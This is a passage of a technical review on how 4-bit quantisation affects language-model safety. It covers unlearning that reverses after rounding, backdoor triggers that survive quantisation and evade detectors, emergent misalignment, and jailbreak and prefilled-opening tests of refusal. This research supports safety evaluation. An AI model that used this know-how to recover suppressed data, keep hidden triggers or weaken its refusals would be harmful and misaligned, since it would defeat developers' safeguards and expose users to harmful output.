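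Across the four methods with some protection, the full-precision models kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget, and this rose to 83% after 4-bit rounding. The table gives their verbatim memorisation scores, which measure how closely a model's continuation of a passage it was supposed to forget matches the real one. Lower scores mean better forgetting.

| Model | News, full | News, 8-bit | News, 4-bit | Books, full | Books, 8-bit | Books, 4-bit |
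|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 58.4 | 40.8 | 34.2 | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Gradient ascent + retain training | 0.0 | 0.0 | 25.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 |
| Gradient ascent + KL penalty | 14.1 | 15.3 | 33.8 | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| NPO + retain training | 0.3 | 0.1 | 33.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |
| NPO + KL penalty | 16.6 | 17.0 | 34.1 | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |

At 8 bits, the unlearned models score about the same as at full precision. At 4 bits, three of the four news models recite almost as much as the quantised original. Their knowledge of the retain set also returns. With gradient ascent and a KL penalty, the retain-set score rose from 23.1 to 45.8 after rounding, close to the quantised original's 48.2. Taken alone, that increase would make quantisation look like an improvement.

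The reversal is not always complete. On the books, gradient ascent with retain training returned only to 17.9, far below the 85.3 of the quantised original model. Calibration made little difference on the news articles. For gradient ascent with a KL penalty, verbatim memorisation was 33.7 with AWQ and 33.2 with GPTQ, compared with 33.8 with round-to-nearest.

Wang and colleagues report that the unlearned models' retained knowledge of the news articles rises from about 13% to 54% after 4-bit rounding. Those percentages match the average verbatim score of the four protected methods divided by 58.4, the original model's score at full precision. But rounding also makes the original model recite less, lowering its score to 34.2. The quantised unlearned models reach about 92% of that score. Wang and colleagues' baseline scores are identical to Zhang and colleagues' to the decimal, so the two papers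 do not count as independent measurements.

Mishra and Mehreen trained their own model on the news articles, using gradient ascent with retain training. Its verbatim score was 0 at 16 bits and 24.4 at 4 bits, compared with 36.2 for the quantised original model.

Other results go against this pattern. Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, fully fine-tuned Llama-2-7B with the same methods and found almost no recovery at 4 bits. On the books, gradient ascent with either form of protection scored 0 for verbatim memorisation at both 16 and 4 bits. The 16-bit models still scored 68.7 and 62.1 on the retain set, against 69.6 before unlearning, so they had not forgotten everything else. On the news articles, some models had barely unlearned, which left little forgetting for quantisation to undo. One scored 52.2 at 16 bits, against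 56.9 for the original.

The two groups tuned their training settings separately, so the reversal probably depends on those settings as well as the number of bits. The learning rate is an obvious candidate because a higher rate produces larger updates.

### Attempts to make unlearning survive

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, SURE, makes larger changes to fewer parts of the model. It raises the learning rate from the usual 0.00001 or less to between 0.00005 and 0.0002, and updates only the modules with the largest gradients on the forget set.

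Wang and colleagues instead round the most sensitive weights during training, so that the model learns to forget despite the rounding error. They found that disturbing about 0.1% of the parameters was enough. They also update only the layers that matter most for forgetting. Here are the 4-bit results on the news articles for gradient ascent with a KL penalty:

| 4-bit model | Verbatim memorisation | Knowledge of forget set | Knowledge of retain set |
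|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 34.2 | 54.4 | 48.2 |
| Retrained without the forget set | 18.5 | 36.0 | 46.5 |
| Unlearned, no remedy | 33.8 | 50.9 | 45.8 |
| Unlearned with SURE | 19.3 | 34.6 | 32.5 |
| Unlearned with Wang and colleagues' method | 22.2 | 33.0 | 38.9 |

Both remedies bring memorisation close to the level of a model that never saw the articles, but they also remove knowledge the model should have kept. Wang and colleagues' method preserves more of that knowledge here, while SURE does slightly better on verbatim memorisation.

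SURE can do more serious damage elsewhere. When Zhang and colleagues combined it with gradient ascent and retain training on the books, the full-precision model's score on a truthfulness test fell from 35.1 to 0.2 and its trivia score from 6.7 to 0.

Mishra and Mehreen add a loss that pushes the unlearned model's logits (its raw output scores) at least a set distance from the original's. They conclude that this preserves forgetting at 4 bits, but their results on the news articles do not support that. Across the settings they tried, 4-bit verbatim memorisation ranged from 24.2 to 37.0, compared with 24.4 without the extra loss. A gap between the logits also doesn't guarantee that individual weights cross a rounding boundary, because many small weight changes can add up to a large change in output.

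Abitante and colleagues train a LoRA adapter at a higher learning rate, merge it into the model and then round the merged model to 4 bits. Their best result was on the books, using gradient ascent with a KL penalty. Verbatim memorisation was 0 at 16 bits and 0.14 at 4 bits, and knowledge of the forget set was 0 at both. On the news articles, the same method still scored 52.3 for verbatim memorisation at 16 bits, so it had hardly worked even before rounding. Forgetting trained through an adapter can evidently survive 4-bit rounding, but their fully fine-tuned models did not recover the text either, so it is unclear whether the adapter helped.

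### Whether trained triggers wash out

There is much less evidence on triggers in language models than on unlearning. The most useful measurements come from *Quantized Delta Weight Is Safety Keeper* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2024), which reports on fine-tuned chat models of 7 and 13 billion parameters. A trigger made some models begin their answers with a fixed sentence and made others comply with harmful requests. The table gives the share of triggered prompts that produced the behaviour after the longest training run.

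| Model and behaviour | Full precision | 8-bit | GPTQ | 1-bit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, fixed sentence | 95% | 94% | 94% | 9% |
| Llama-2-13B, fixed sentence | 62% | 61% | 62% | 13% |
| Mistral-7B, fixed sentence | 83% | 83% | 86% | 34% |
| Qwen2-7B, fixed sentence | 32% | 29% | 32% | 0% |
| Llama-2-7B, harmful compliance | 47% | 47% | 49% | 0% |
| Llama-2-13B, harmful compliance | 65% | 65% | 66% | 1% |

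Quantising the whole model made almost no difference. With about 100 prompts per test, changes of 1 to 3 percentage points could easily be due to chance. Liu and colleagues also don't give the bit width of their GPTQ baseline, so these may not be 4-bit results.

Some of the behaviours were also not very narrow. Llama-2-7B produced the fixed sentence on 54% of prompts without the trigger, and Mistral-7B on 60%. Harmful compliance in Llama-2-13B is a better test, because it occurred on only 5% of prompts without the trigger and 65% with it, and it survived just as well as the other behaviours.

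The last column of the table covers a different kind of compression, which keeps the starting model's weights at full precision and reduces only the fine-tuning change to 1 bit per weight. Every weight in a matrix then moves up or down by the same amount. This removed most of the triggered behaviour, so a report that a trigger disappeared "after quantisation" needs to specify what was quantised.

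Liu and colleagues fine-tuned at learning rates similar to those in the unlearning studies, so small updates alone are not enough for rounding to erase a behaviour. Triggers may survive rounding better because the training rewards one definite response, whereas unlearning has to suppress existing knowledge without disturbing related knowledge. None of these experiments tests that explanation directly.

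In *Quantization Blindspots*, Pandey and Ye (2025) measured triggers at a known 4-bit width, but in small image classifiers. On a set of everyday objects, the trigger worked on 99.8% of images at 32 and 8 bits and on 91.0% at a simulated 4 bits. Ordinary accuracy fell from 90.8% to 52.7% at 4 bits, so the trigger survived better than the classifier's normal function. On traffic signs, the trigger worked on 99.4% of images at 32 and 8 bits and on 99.3% at 4 bits, and ordinary accuracy barely changed.

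Pandey and Ye also tried five methods for detecting the triggers. Only one detected them in the 32-bit models, and it failed on both models quantised to 8 bits, even though the triggers still worked.

For models that process both images and text, *TrojanMaxxing* (2026) reports that some triggers survive 4-bit or 8-bit rounding while others vanish, often along with the model's usefulness. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) studies the reverse case, in which behaviours appear only after quantisation. These behaviours often don't carry over from one quantiser to another.

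A 4-bit build can therefore keep, lose or even gain a triggered behaviour. The results for language models give no reason to expect quantisation to remove triggered behaviours as readily as it undoes unlearning, but they cover only a few models, none confirmed to be a 4-bit build. The section on low-precision tests discusses what can be concluded when a test finds no triggered behaviour.

### Adapters, bases and merges

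Many experiments on open models train a LoRA adapter instead of the whole model. "Fine-tuned in 4-bit" can then mean several procedures, and the step-size argument applies to only some of them.

In QLoRA, the BF16 adapter stays separate from the NF4 base model, so the step-size argument does not apply to the adapter. The base model's rounding errors are present throughout training, so the adapter may learn to compensate for some of them.

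Someone might then attach the same adapter to a different base, such as the BF16 original or a GPTQ build. The adapter's weights stay the same, but the rounding errors it learned to offset are gone or replaced by others, which could strengthen or weaken the trained behaviour. The unlearning and trigger studies above do not measure this effect, but a researcher can check for it by running the same prompts on both bases.

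Merging adds the adapter's correction to the base weights and stores the sum. In BF16, an update of 0.00002 to a weight near 0.02 is about a sixth of the gap between neighbouring values, so about 1 weight in 6 moves by the full gap of 0.00012 and the rest stay the same. The same derivation as before suggests that this rounding is usually harmless. In the layer with 4,096 inputs, it adds an error of about 0.002, while the fine-tuning change is 0.082. Merging in FP16, which has finer spacing, makes the error smaller.

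Rounding the merged model to 4 bits can erase the adapter's correction, because the correction is rounded along with the base weights. The worst case is probably to unpack a 4-bit base to 16 bits, merge the adapter into it and round the result back to the same 4-bit format. Every weight then starts at a value that the format can represent, instead of at a random point between two rounding midpoints. Rounding therefore removes any update smaller than half the gap to the next value, and a small adapter disappears almost completely.

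The argument that the average update survives rounding fails here because its main assumption is false. The same problem could affect someone who fine-tunes a model released in 4-bit form, such as Kimi K2 Thinking, and then rounds it back to that format.

### Emergent misalignment as a hard case

Emergent misalignment is a broad change in behaviour that follows from narrow training. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that GPT-4o fine-tuned on insecure code sometimes gave hostile or harmful answers to unrelated questions. Open models did so less often.

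When a replication on a small open model finds little or no misalignment, 4-bit training or testing could be the cause, but so could differences in model family, model size, training data or adapter settings. The replications did not isolate the effect of precision, so they do not establish whether it was responsible.

A cleaner experiment would train one adapter on a 16-bit base and another on a 4-bit base, with the same data and settings, and test each adapter on both bases. It should also check whether the model still writes insecure code, the narrow behaviour it was trained on. If a 4-bit model still does this but no longer gives hostile answers, rounding has not simply restored the original model. If both behaviours disappear, it becomes more plausible that rounding reversed the fine-tuning, as has been seen with unlearning.

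Such an experiment needs many samples, because misaligned answers can be rare. If the true rate is 5% in one build and 2.5% in the other, detecting the difference reliably takes about 900 answers from each, assuming the answers are independent. Repeated answers to the same few questions are not fully independent, so more are needed.

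## What 4-bit quantisation does to refusal

Refusal is a much broader behaviour than the triggers and forgotten texts of the previous section, because developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests in general. Researchers still disagree about whether it survives 4-bit quantisation. Some have measured large losses of refusal, others little change, and a few have found models that refuse more at 4 bits than at 16. Differences in models, quantisers, prompts and labels explain part of the disagreement. Part of it probably reflects real variation in the effect, which seems to depend on the individual build.

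### Shift and churn

To compare two builds, an evaluator runs the same n prompts through both and labels each reply as compliance or refusal. Let x be the number of prompts on which only the original complies, and y the number on which only the 4-bit build complies. Then

shift = (y − x) / n

churn = (x + y) / n

The shift is the change in the rate of compliance, and churn is the share of prompts whose label changes in either direction. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, compared three chat models with their 4-bit copies on 562 harmful requests:

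| Model | Only the original complied | Only the 4-bit build complied | Churn | Shift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 33 | 68 | 18.0% | +6.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 52 | 52 | 18.5% | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 27 | 18 | 8.0% | −1.6 |

Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B have almost the same churn, but in Llama-3.2-3B the changes cancel exactly. McNemar's test, the usual significance test for a shift, uses only the changed labels. It gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as 33 to 68 if each change were equally likely to go in either direction.

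The distinction goes back to Dutta, Krishnan and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, who counted answers that flipped between right and wrong on multiple-choice tests. Quantised models gained about as many right answers as they lost, even though they had more right answers to lose and only one option per question was correct. Dutta and colleagues explain that a model's preference for its chosen option is stronger, on average, when the choice is right, so wrong answers change more often. With four options, a changed wrong answer also has at least a one-in-three chance of becoming right. Suppose a model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly, and quantisation changes 3% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones. It loses 21 right answers. If 35% of the 60 changed wrong answers become right, it gains 21, and its accuracy stays at 70%.

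Churn on its own is weak evidence that 4-bit rounding matters, because much milder changes also produce it. Kaya built an 8-bit copy of each model and found its predictions on ordinary text almost unchanged. But only 8%, 35% and 7% of the replies matched the original's word for word, and the label changed on 9.6%, 10.1% and 3.0% of prompts. The rate shifted by +0.7, −1.2 and −1.2 points, none distinguishable from zero. Rerunning the original weights gave identical text every time, so the software was not the cause. A tiny difference in the model can change one early token and therefore the rest of the reply. A 4-bit result is therefore convincing only if the rate changes in the 4-bit build but not in the 8-bit build.

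Sampling, in which the model picks each token partly at random, changes about as many labels as 4-bit rounding. In Qwen2.5-3B, two sampled runs of the same BF16 weights disagreed on 15.1% of Kaya's prompts, while a BF16 run and a 4-bit run disagreed on 18.1%. In Llama-3.2-3B, the figures were 18.9% and 19.4%. Larsen (2025) found in *The Instability of Safety* that, without quantisation, the rate of flipped refusal labels in Llama 3.1 8B rose from 5.1% at temperature 0, where there is almost no randomness, to 23.6% at temperature 1.

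High churn also makes small shifts harder to detect. *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect*, by Zhuang, Li and Fan, adapts a formula to quantisation tests for calculating the smallest shift that can be reliably detected. At 18% churn, this is about 5 percentage points with 562 prompts and 12 with 100.

### Which answers change

The labels that change mostly belong to prompts on which the model was nearly undecided. Let the margin m measure how strongly the model leans towards refusal, with negative values for compliance. If rounding adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to the margin, a refusal turns into compliance with probability

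Φ(−m/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A refusal with a margin of half a standard deviation flips 31% of the time, and one with a margin of three standard deviations about 0.1% of the time.

*QuantiBias* (2026) uses this model to explain why quantised models kept refusing overtly harmful requests while their open-ended answers became more biased. Safety training directly rewards these refusals, which would give them wide margins. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) tests the idea on reward models, which score other models' replies. Across 30 combinations of model and quantiser, 88.9–100% of the changed decisions had margins below 2σ. The formula was less accurate for chat models that judge replies. It predicted that a 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B would change 23.6% of its verdicts, but the model changed 37.6%.

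Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama (2026) propose that quantisation mainly shrinks margins. According to *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), they model the new margin as

m′ ≈ c · m + d

with c usually below one, and report that the fit predicts flip rates for 16 language models. Shrinking alone can't change a label, because c · m has the same sign as m. The changes must come from the offset d, or from noise that a smaller margin resists less well.

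With c = 0.9 and d = −0.5, the offset turns every refusal with a margin below about 0.56 into compliance and no compliance into refusal, so every changed label lowers the refusal rate. Noise changes labels in both directions, and the changes cancel if equally many prompts lie just on either side of the boundary. But if the model refuses almost everything before quantisation, as it may on a set of plainly harmful requests, few compliant replies are left to become refusals, and even unbiased noise can lower the refusal rate.

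*Sirius-Tiamat* found no shrinkage at 4 bits in the small encoder it studies. The fitted c was 1.01 and the offset was −0.43, with more scatter than at 8 bits. Because the encoder is not a chat model, this result suggests only that Wu and colleagues' pattern may not hold for every model.

### Audits that disagree

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) reports the most alarming results. It covers 51 combinations of model and format, using six models of up to about 7 billion parameters. The formats are llama.cpp files at seven levels of precision, plus 4-bit AWQ and GPTQ builds. Kadadekar ran the same quality and safety tests on every build. In nine builds, refusal fell by at least 10 points while quality fell by no more than 2. A tenth build qualified when quality was allowed to fall by up to 5 points. BERTScore, the quality measure shown here, compares a model's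 text with a reference text.

| Model | Format | Change in BERTScore | Change in refusal (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | GPTQ | +8.49 | −68.18 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | AWQ | +8.27 | −61.82 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.21 | −55.45 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | AWQ | −0.83 | −22.73 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GPTQ | 0.00 | −20.91 |
| Mistral-7B | AWQ | −1.46 | −15.91 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Q3_K_S | +0.98 | −13.64 |
| Mistral-7B | GPTQ | −0.26 | −12.27 |
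| Qwen2.5-7B | Q2_K | +2.39 | −12.27 |
| Mistral-7B | Q2_K | −2.12 | −11.36 |

Seven of the ten are 4-bit AWQ or GPTQ builds. Kadadekar tested only 11 AWQ and GPTQ builds, so most of them failed. None of the six Q4_K_M builds is in the table, and their refusal rates, measured with the study's main judge model, changed by at most 2.7 points.

These figures need some caution because rounding rarely improves a quality score by 8 points, so something else may also differ between the Llama-3.2-1B builds and their baseline. Kadadekar ran the llama.cpp files through one program and the AWQ and GPTQ builds through others, and a change in inference engine or prompt formatting could affect both quality and refusal. By the judge's labels, the largest changes were also smaller than in the table, at 56.8 points for AWQ, 51.4 for GPTQ and 8.2 for Q3_K_S, so the Q3_K_S build would not reach the 10-point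 threshold. The AWQ and GPTQ builds of the smallest models show large losses by either measure.

Prasad and Pal (2026) found much less cause for concern in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*. They tested nine models at three precisions (FP16, 8-bit GPTQ and 4-bit AWQ) and six temperatures, and used six judge models to label about 322,000 replies. At 4 bits, attack success (the share of attacks that obtain a harmful reply) stayed the same or fell in seven of the nine models. Safety worsened most clearly in SmolLM3-3B, the least safe model at full precision, where attack success rose from 18.5% to 36.0%. Temperature had a larger effect on individual decisions. At temperature 1, up to 53% of a vulnerable model's decisions were unstable, even where average attack success had barely changed. Quantisation and high temperature did not systematically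 worsen each other's effects.

A broader audit by Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025) covers 66 quantised variants, using a judge model whose labels they checked against human labels. According to Kaya's summary, no quantisation method was consistently the safest. *Q-resafe* (2025) also varies the calibration data and decoding settings. It compares quantisation with and without fine-tuning on different kinds of data, and in one test generates 49 replies to each request under different sampling settings. For one prompt, lowering the temperature of Llama-2-7B-chat from 0.9 to 0.7 turned a refusal into a harmful reply.

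### Model size, judges and prompts

Small models had the biggest losses in both large audits, Llama-3.2-1B in Kadadekar's and SmolLM3-3B in Prasad and Pal's. Kaya also cites a 2026 study by Park, Kim and Lee in which safety failures at 2 bits were concentrated in the smallest models. But size can't be the whole explanation. Mistral-7B lost 12 to 16 points under GPTQ and AWQ, while some smaller models in Prasad and Pal's audit presumably lost nothing, and Kaya's three models behave differently despite being about the same size. How firmly the full-precision model refuses may matter more than its size.

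There is little evidence on larger models. *The model you audit is not the model you ship* (Ferrara, 2026) lists Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma-4-31B among the models tested for a benchmark of quantisation-induced bias. This appears to be the benchmark in *QuantiBias*, where refusal held up. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou tested 11 models of 3.8 to 72 billion parameters in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* and found no bit width that was safe for all of them. However, they rounded the stored keys and values of earlier tokens, which are activations, so their result does not carry over directly to models with 4-bit weights.

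The choice of judge can greatly change the measured refusal rate. For the Q4_K_M build of Mistral-7B, Kadadekar's phrase matching and judge model gave refusal rates 65 points apart. Phrase matching misses refusals that don't use its listed phrases, and it counts replies that open with an apology and then comply as refusals. Judge models disagree less with one another. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed with Kadadekar's main judge on 89.9% of 11,470 labels. Two judge models can still make the same mistakes, and neither audit's main results rely on human labels.

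Quantising the judge adds further changes in verdict. *The Vulnerability Window* reports that 4-bit rounding changed 6.37% of a Qwen2.5-7B judge's verdicts but moved its accuracy by only 0.07 points. Such a judge may be accurate enough to estimate a rate, but researchers should run it at the same precision on the original model's replies and the 4-bit build's.

Prompt sets also differ in how close their prompts fall to a model's refusal boundary. Plain harmful requests mostly fall far from it, while jailbreaks, which disguise or reframe a request to get past safety training, fall near it more often. Sampling several replies per prompt makes a test even harder to pass, because a single harmful reply can count as a success for the attacker. Under that rule, if each reply independently has a 2% chance of being harmful, an attack with 49 replies succeeds 63% of the time.

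Two studies of Llama-3.2-3B show how much these choices can matter. Kadadekar found that the AWQ build refused 23 points less often and the GPTQ build 21 points less often. In Kaya's jailbreak test, compliance did not change for an AWQ build of the same model and fell by 5.2 points for a GPTQ build. The studies used different prompts, judges and implementations of AWQ and GPTQ, so even their AWQ builds contain different weights. The published numbers are not enough to tell how much each difference contributed.

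### A comparison with an 8-bit control

Kaya's study is smaller than the audits but isolates the effect of rounding more carefully. It covers the chat versions of Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B. The main 4-bit build uses round-to-nearest with groups of 64 weights, the default in mlx-lm, a library for Apple computers. Every model received the same prompts at each precision and generated its most likely reply, up to 128 tokens. Kaya fixed the main tests before collecting the data for them, but recorded this in a private repository rather than a public registry.

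One test gave each model a harmful request and the first eight tokens of a compliant reply, which the model had to continue. Refusal is weakest here because whether a model refuses depends mainly on its opening tokens. The 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B went on to produce harmful content on 24.2% of requests, compared with 18.0% at full precision. This is the +6.2-point shift in the first table (95% interval 2.8 to 9.8). Neither of the other models shifted significantly.

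Qwen2.5-3B shifted by about the same amount, +6.8 points, when Kaya supplied two tokens instead of eight. With no opening, the original complied with 1.6% of the requests and the 4-bit build with 4.3%. A generic agreeable opening gave a smaller shift of 4.3 points, which was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

Human labels gave a much larger estimate for the eight-token test, +19.4 points (interval 6.0 to 33.4). Kaya, the only annotator, labelled all 101 pairs of replies that the judge had labelled differently. Only the 4-bit reply was harmful in 34 of them, and only the original model's reply in 9. Those pairs account for 4.4 points of the estimate. The other 15 points come from a sample of 50 of the 461 pairs in which the judge had given both replies the same label. Each sampled pair therefore represents several prompts, and a handful of pairs determine most of the total.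 The direction of the shift is well supported, but 19.4 points is an unreliable estimate of its size.

The judge's figure is probably too low. Across both builds, the judge labelled 21.1% of Qwen2.5-3B's replies harmful, compared with 38.3% under the human labels. Many replies began like a refusal, then started to comply and hit the 128-token limit. Kaya counted these as harmful, while the judge usually did so only if the reply contained the harmful content itself. With Llama Guard, a separate safety classifier, the shift was +11.0 points.

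The other test used 400 jailbreak prompts and let the models begin their own replies. The model that changed here was Llama-3.2-3B, which complied with 45.0% of the prompts at full precision and 34.8% at 4 bits, a change of −10.3 points (interval −14.0 to −6.2). At 8 bits, its compliance fell by only 1.3 points. The 4-bit drop was about the same with a limit of 384 tokens, but smaller with Llama Guard (7.2 points) and with a different set of harmful requests (5.0 points).

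Kaya first saw the effect on 200 other prompts, where it was −14.5 points. Qwen3-4B shifted by +10.0 points on those prompts, but by only +3.8 on the 400 new ones, which was not significant after correction. An auditor who tested only the first 200 prompts would have reported two large effects in opposite directions.

The 4-bit build of Llama-3.2-3B refused harmless requests written in the style of jailbreaks 5.7 points more often than the original, but its refusal rate on ordinary harmless requests barely changed. This suggests that the build complied less because it had become more sensitive to the style of jailbreaks, not because it recognised harm better. The evidence is weaker than that for the drop in compliance, because Kaya had not planned the comparison on jailbreak-style requests in advance and did not correct it for multiple tests.

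When Kaya supplied a generic opening to the jailbreak prompts, Llama-3.2-3B's shift disappeared (−1.3 points), so its caution seems to take effect when the model chooses how to begin its response. Qwen2.5-3B did not shift on these prompts either, so quantisation may affect it only when a strongly compliant opening is combined with a particular kind of request.

### Mirrored, shuffled and scaled errors

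Qwen2.5-3B might comply more, and Llama-3.2-3B less, after any change to their weights as large as the one 4-bit quantisation makes. To test this, Kaya computed the rounding error E of every quantised matrix and added altered versions of E to the full-precision weights W.

The mirrored build, W − E, reverses the sign of every error. The shuffled builds keep the same errors but rearrange them within each group of 64 weights. The Gaussian builds replace the errors with random noise of equal total size in each row of the matrix. The scaled builds use half or twice the real error. As a check, Kaya built W + E in BF16. This build should behave like the real 4-bit build if the change comes from the weights rather than the software that handles 4-bit files.

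| Build | Qwen2.5-3B, supplied opening | Llama-3.2-3B, jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit build | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| W + E in BF16 | +4.8 | −10.7 |
| Mirrored error | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Shuffled errors (three builds) | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Gaussian errors (three builds) | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |
| Half the error | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Twice the error | +10.7 | −17.8 |

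The six random builds averaged +0.4 points for Qwen2.5-3B and −1.1 for Llama-3.2-3B, both indistinguishable from zero. If each model tended to shift in one direction whenever it was disturbed, these averages should have resembled the real shift.

The mirrored and scaled builds fit a simple approximation. If R is the rate of compliance, smoothed so that it has a gradient G with respect to the weights, then for an error scaled by a factor a,

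R(W + aE) ≈ R(W) + a⟨G, E⟩ + a²C

The middle term depends on how the pattern of errors lines up with the directions that matter for compliance. It doubles when the error doubles, changes sign when the error is mirrored, and averages zero over random patterns. The last term, from curvature, keeps its sign when the error is mirrored. Half the difference between the shifts in the real and mirrored builds therefore estimates the middle term, and half their sum estimates the curvature term. The middle term is an estimated −7.0 points for Llama-3.2-3B and +4.6 for Qwen2.5-3B, and the curvature term is −3.3 and +1.6, so most of each model's shift reverses when the error is mirrored.

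The direction of both shifts depends on the pattern of errors, so Kaya is right in that sense to call them specific to the rounding error. But this does not mean that rounding is more harmful than other disturbances. One Gaussian build moved Llama-3.2-3B by +6.5 points and one shuffled build by −7.3. The six random results have a standard deviation of about 5 points, so the real build's −10.3 is less than two standard deviations from their average. For Qwen2.5-3B, the gap is nearly three standard deviations. Kaya's intervals for the difference between real and random errors reflect uncertainty about the prompts, not about which six random errors were drawn. The real error could therefore be an unlucky draw from the same distribution as the random ones, at least in Llama-3.2-3B.

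A build's quantisation error may affect refusal because of something particular to that error, or just by chance. The difference matters little to someone who uses only that build, because the error is the same on every prompt, but it matters for predicting how the next build will behave. If the effect is mostly chance, one quantiser's effect on refusal is a poor guide to another's.

Two results hint at a more systematic effect on refusal. In Llama-3.2-3B, the MXFP4 error is nearly orthogonal to the default build's error (cosine similarity 0.07), yet the MXFP4 build's refusal shifted in the same direction as the default build's and by more, at −16.0 points. In Qwen2.5-3B, AWQ's error had a cosine similarity of 0.04 with the default build's error, and AWQ still reproduced the shift, at +4.8 points. That cosine is hard to interpret, though, because AWQ rescales the weights. Two matches are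 too few to establish a common cause.

The study ran the full set of controls only in the two settings that had shown a shift, and its main judge was a 4-bit model from the same family as Qwen2.5-3B. It did not test bitsandbytes, which many safety researchers use, or any model above 4 billion parameters. Because the effect of 4-bit rounding had opposite signs in such similar models, its average across chat models could be positive, negative or zero.

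### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues reported in 2024 that refusal depends largely on a single direction in a model's residual stream. Removing this direction produces a model that rarely refuses, and Kaya used such a model to generate the compliant openings. Rounding may cause the shifts by pushing the model's activations along this direction.

Kaya measured each model's position along the refusal direction just before each reply began. The 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B shifted by −0.80, away from refusal, and the 4-bit Llama-3.2-3B shifted by +0.13, towards it. For both models, the mirrored builds shifted in the opposite direction.

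But the same movement occurred where behaviour did not change. A Gaussian build of Qwen2.5-3B moved by −0.66 and the MXFP4 build by −0.61, and neither became significantly more compliant. The default 4-bit build's behaviour did not change on the jailbreak prompts, yet it moved even further there, by −1.42. The Llama-3.2-3B build with twice the error had the largest drop in compliance, even though it moved away from refusal, by −0.33. Across all builds tested, movement and behaviour were weakly correlated (−0.44 in Qwen2.5-3B, which was not significant, and −0.54 in Llama-3.2-3B).

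Quantisation hardly changes the refusal direction. In Kadadekar's study, the refusal directions of the quantised and original models had a cosine similarity above 0.97 in every build tested, including those that had lost most of their refusals, so checking the direction can't yet replace a behavioural test. Kadadekar also found that neurons associated with safety had 1.39 times as much quantisation error as others, but this was equally true of builds whose refusal had held up.

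### Predicting a shift without testing refusal

Safety tests take time, so people often check a quantised model with a quicker measure. Kaya's builds allow safety test results to be compared with two such measures, bits per weight and loss of likelihood. Loss of likelihood is the rise in log perplexity on the original model's replies to harmless prompts.

| Build | Bits per weight | Qwen2.5-3B: likelihood loss | Qwen2.5-3B: shift | Llama-3.2-3B: likelihood loss | Llama-3.2-3B: shift |
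|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 8.50 | 0.000 | +0.7 | 0.000 | −1.3 |
| 4-bit, groups of 32 | 5.00 | 0.108 | +4.1 | 0.026 | – |
| Q4_K_M | 5.00 | – | −1.2 | – | +2.5 |
| Mixed 4- and 6-bit | 4.77 | 0.114 | +8.0 | 0.028 | – |
| 4-bit, groups of 64 | 4.50 | 0.144 | +6.2 | 0.038 | −10.3 |
| AWQ | 4.50 | 0.080 | +4.8 | 0.032 | +1.0 |
| GPTQ | 4.50 | failed | – | 0.043 | −5.2 |
| MXFP4 | 4.25 | 0.265 | −0.7 | 0.069 | −16.0 |

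Bits per weight separate the 8-bit builds from the rest but don't predict how refusal changes among the 4-bit builds. At 5.00 bits per weight, round-to-nearest changes Qwen2.5-3B's refusal rate, but Q4_K_M does not. At 4.50 bits, Llama-3.2-3B's refusal rate changes by −10.3, −5.2 or +1.0 points, depending on the quantiser.

Likelihood can identify a broken build, such as the failed GPTQ version of Qwen2.5-3B, which lost more than 9 units, but it is not a reliable test of refusal. Apart from that build, MXFP4 reduced Qwen2.5-3B's likelihood the most, yet it did not shift the model's behaviour. In Llama-3.2-3B, the behaviour shifts of the quantised builds in the table roughly follow the likelihood loss, but those of the random builds do not. All six random builds lost 0.065 to 0.069 or slightly less, and their shifts ranged from −7.3 to +6.5 points. The build with half the rounding error lost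 only 0.005, a rise in perplexity of about 0.5%, but was already 5.8 points less compliant. Xu and colleagues found a similar gap when they rounded the stored keys and values in Mistral-7B, which lost 15.2% of its refusals while its perplexity rose by 3%.

Quality scores are no better at predicting safety. Kadadekar correlated 36 pairs of quality and safety measures across the formats of each model. Every pair correlated positively in at least one model and negatively in at least one other. Each correlation rests on only a few formats, so some of the signs are probably due to chance. The ten builds in the earlier table are stronger evidence, because a team that checked quality alone would have approved them.

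Kadadekar proposes a screen based on how refusals are worded. Builds that lose refusals also tend to lose their stock openings and write longer, more varied refusals. The screen flagged all ten dangerous builds and left 23 of 45 as low risk. However, Kadadekar chose its features and thresholds on those same builds. The screen also requires replies to harmful requests, and anyone who has those replies can label them directly.

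Using more bits is the safest available choice. None of Kaya's 8-bit builds shifted significantly after correction, and Kadadekar's 8-bit llama.cpp files changed refusal by at most 2.6 points. At 4 bits, Q4_K_M has the best record. It showed no shift in Kaya's two tests, and it changed refusal by at most 2.7 points in Kadadekar's six models, according to the judge's labels. Kadadekar still rejected one of the six after further safety checks, so each Q4_K_M build still needs testing.

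### What repair methods claim

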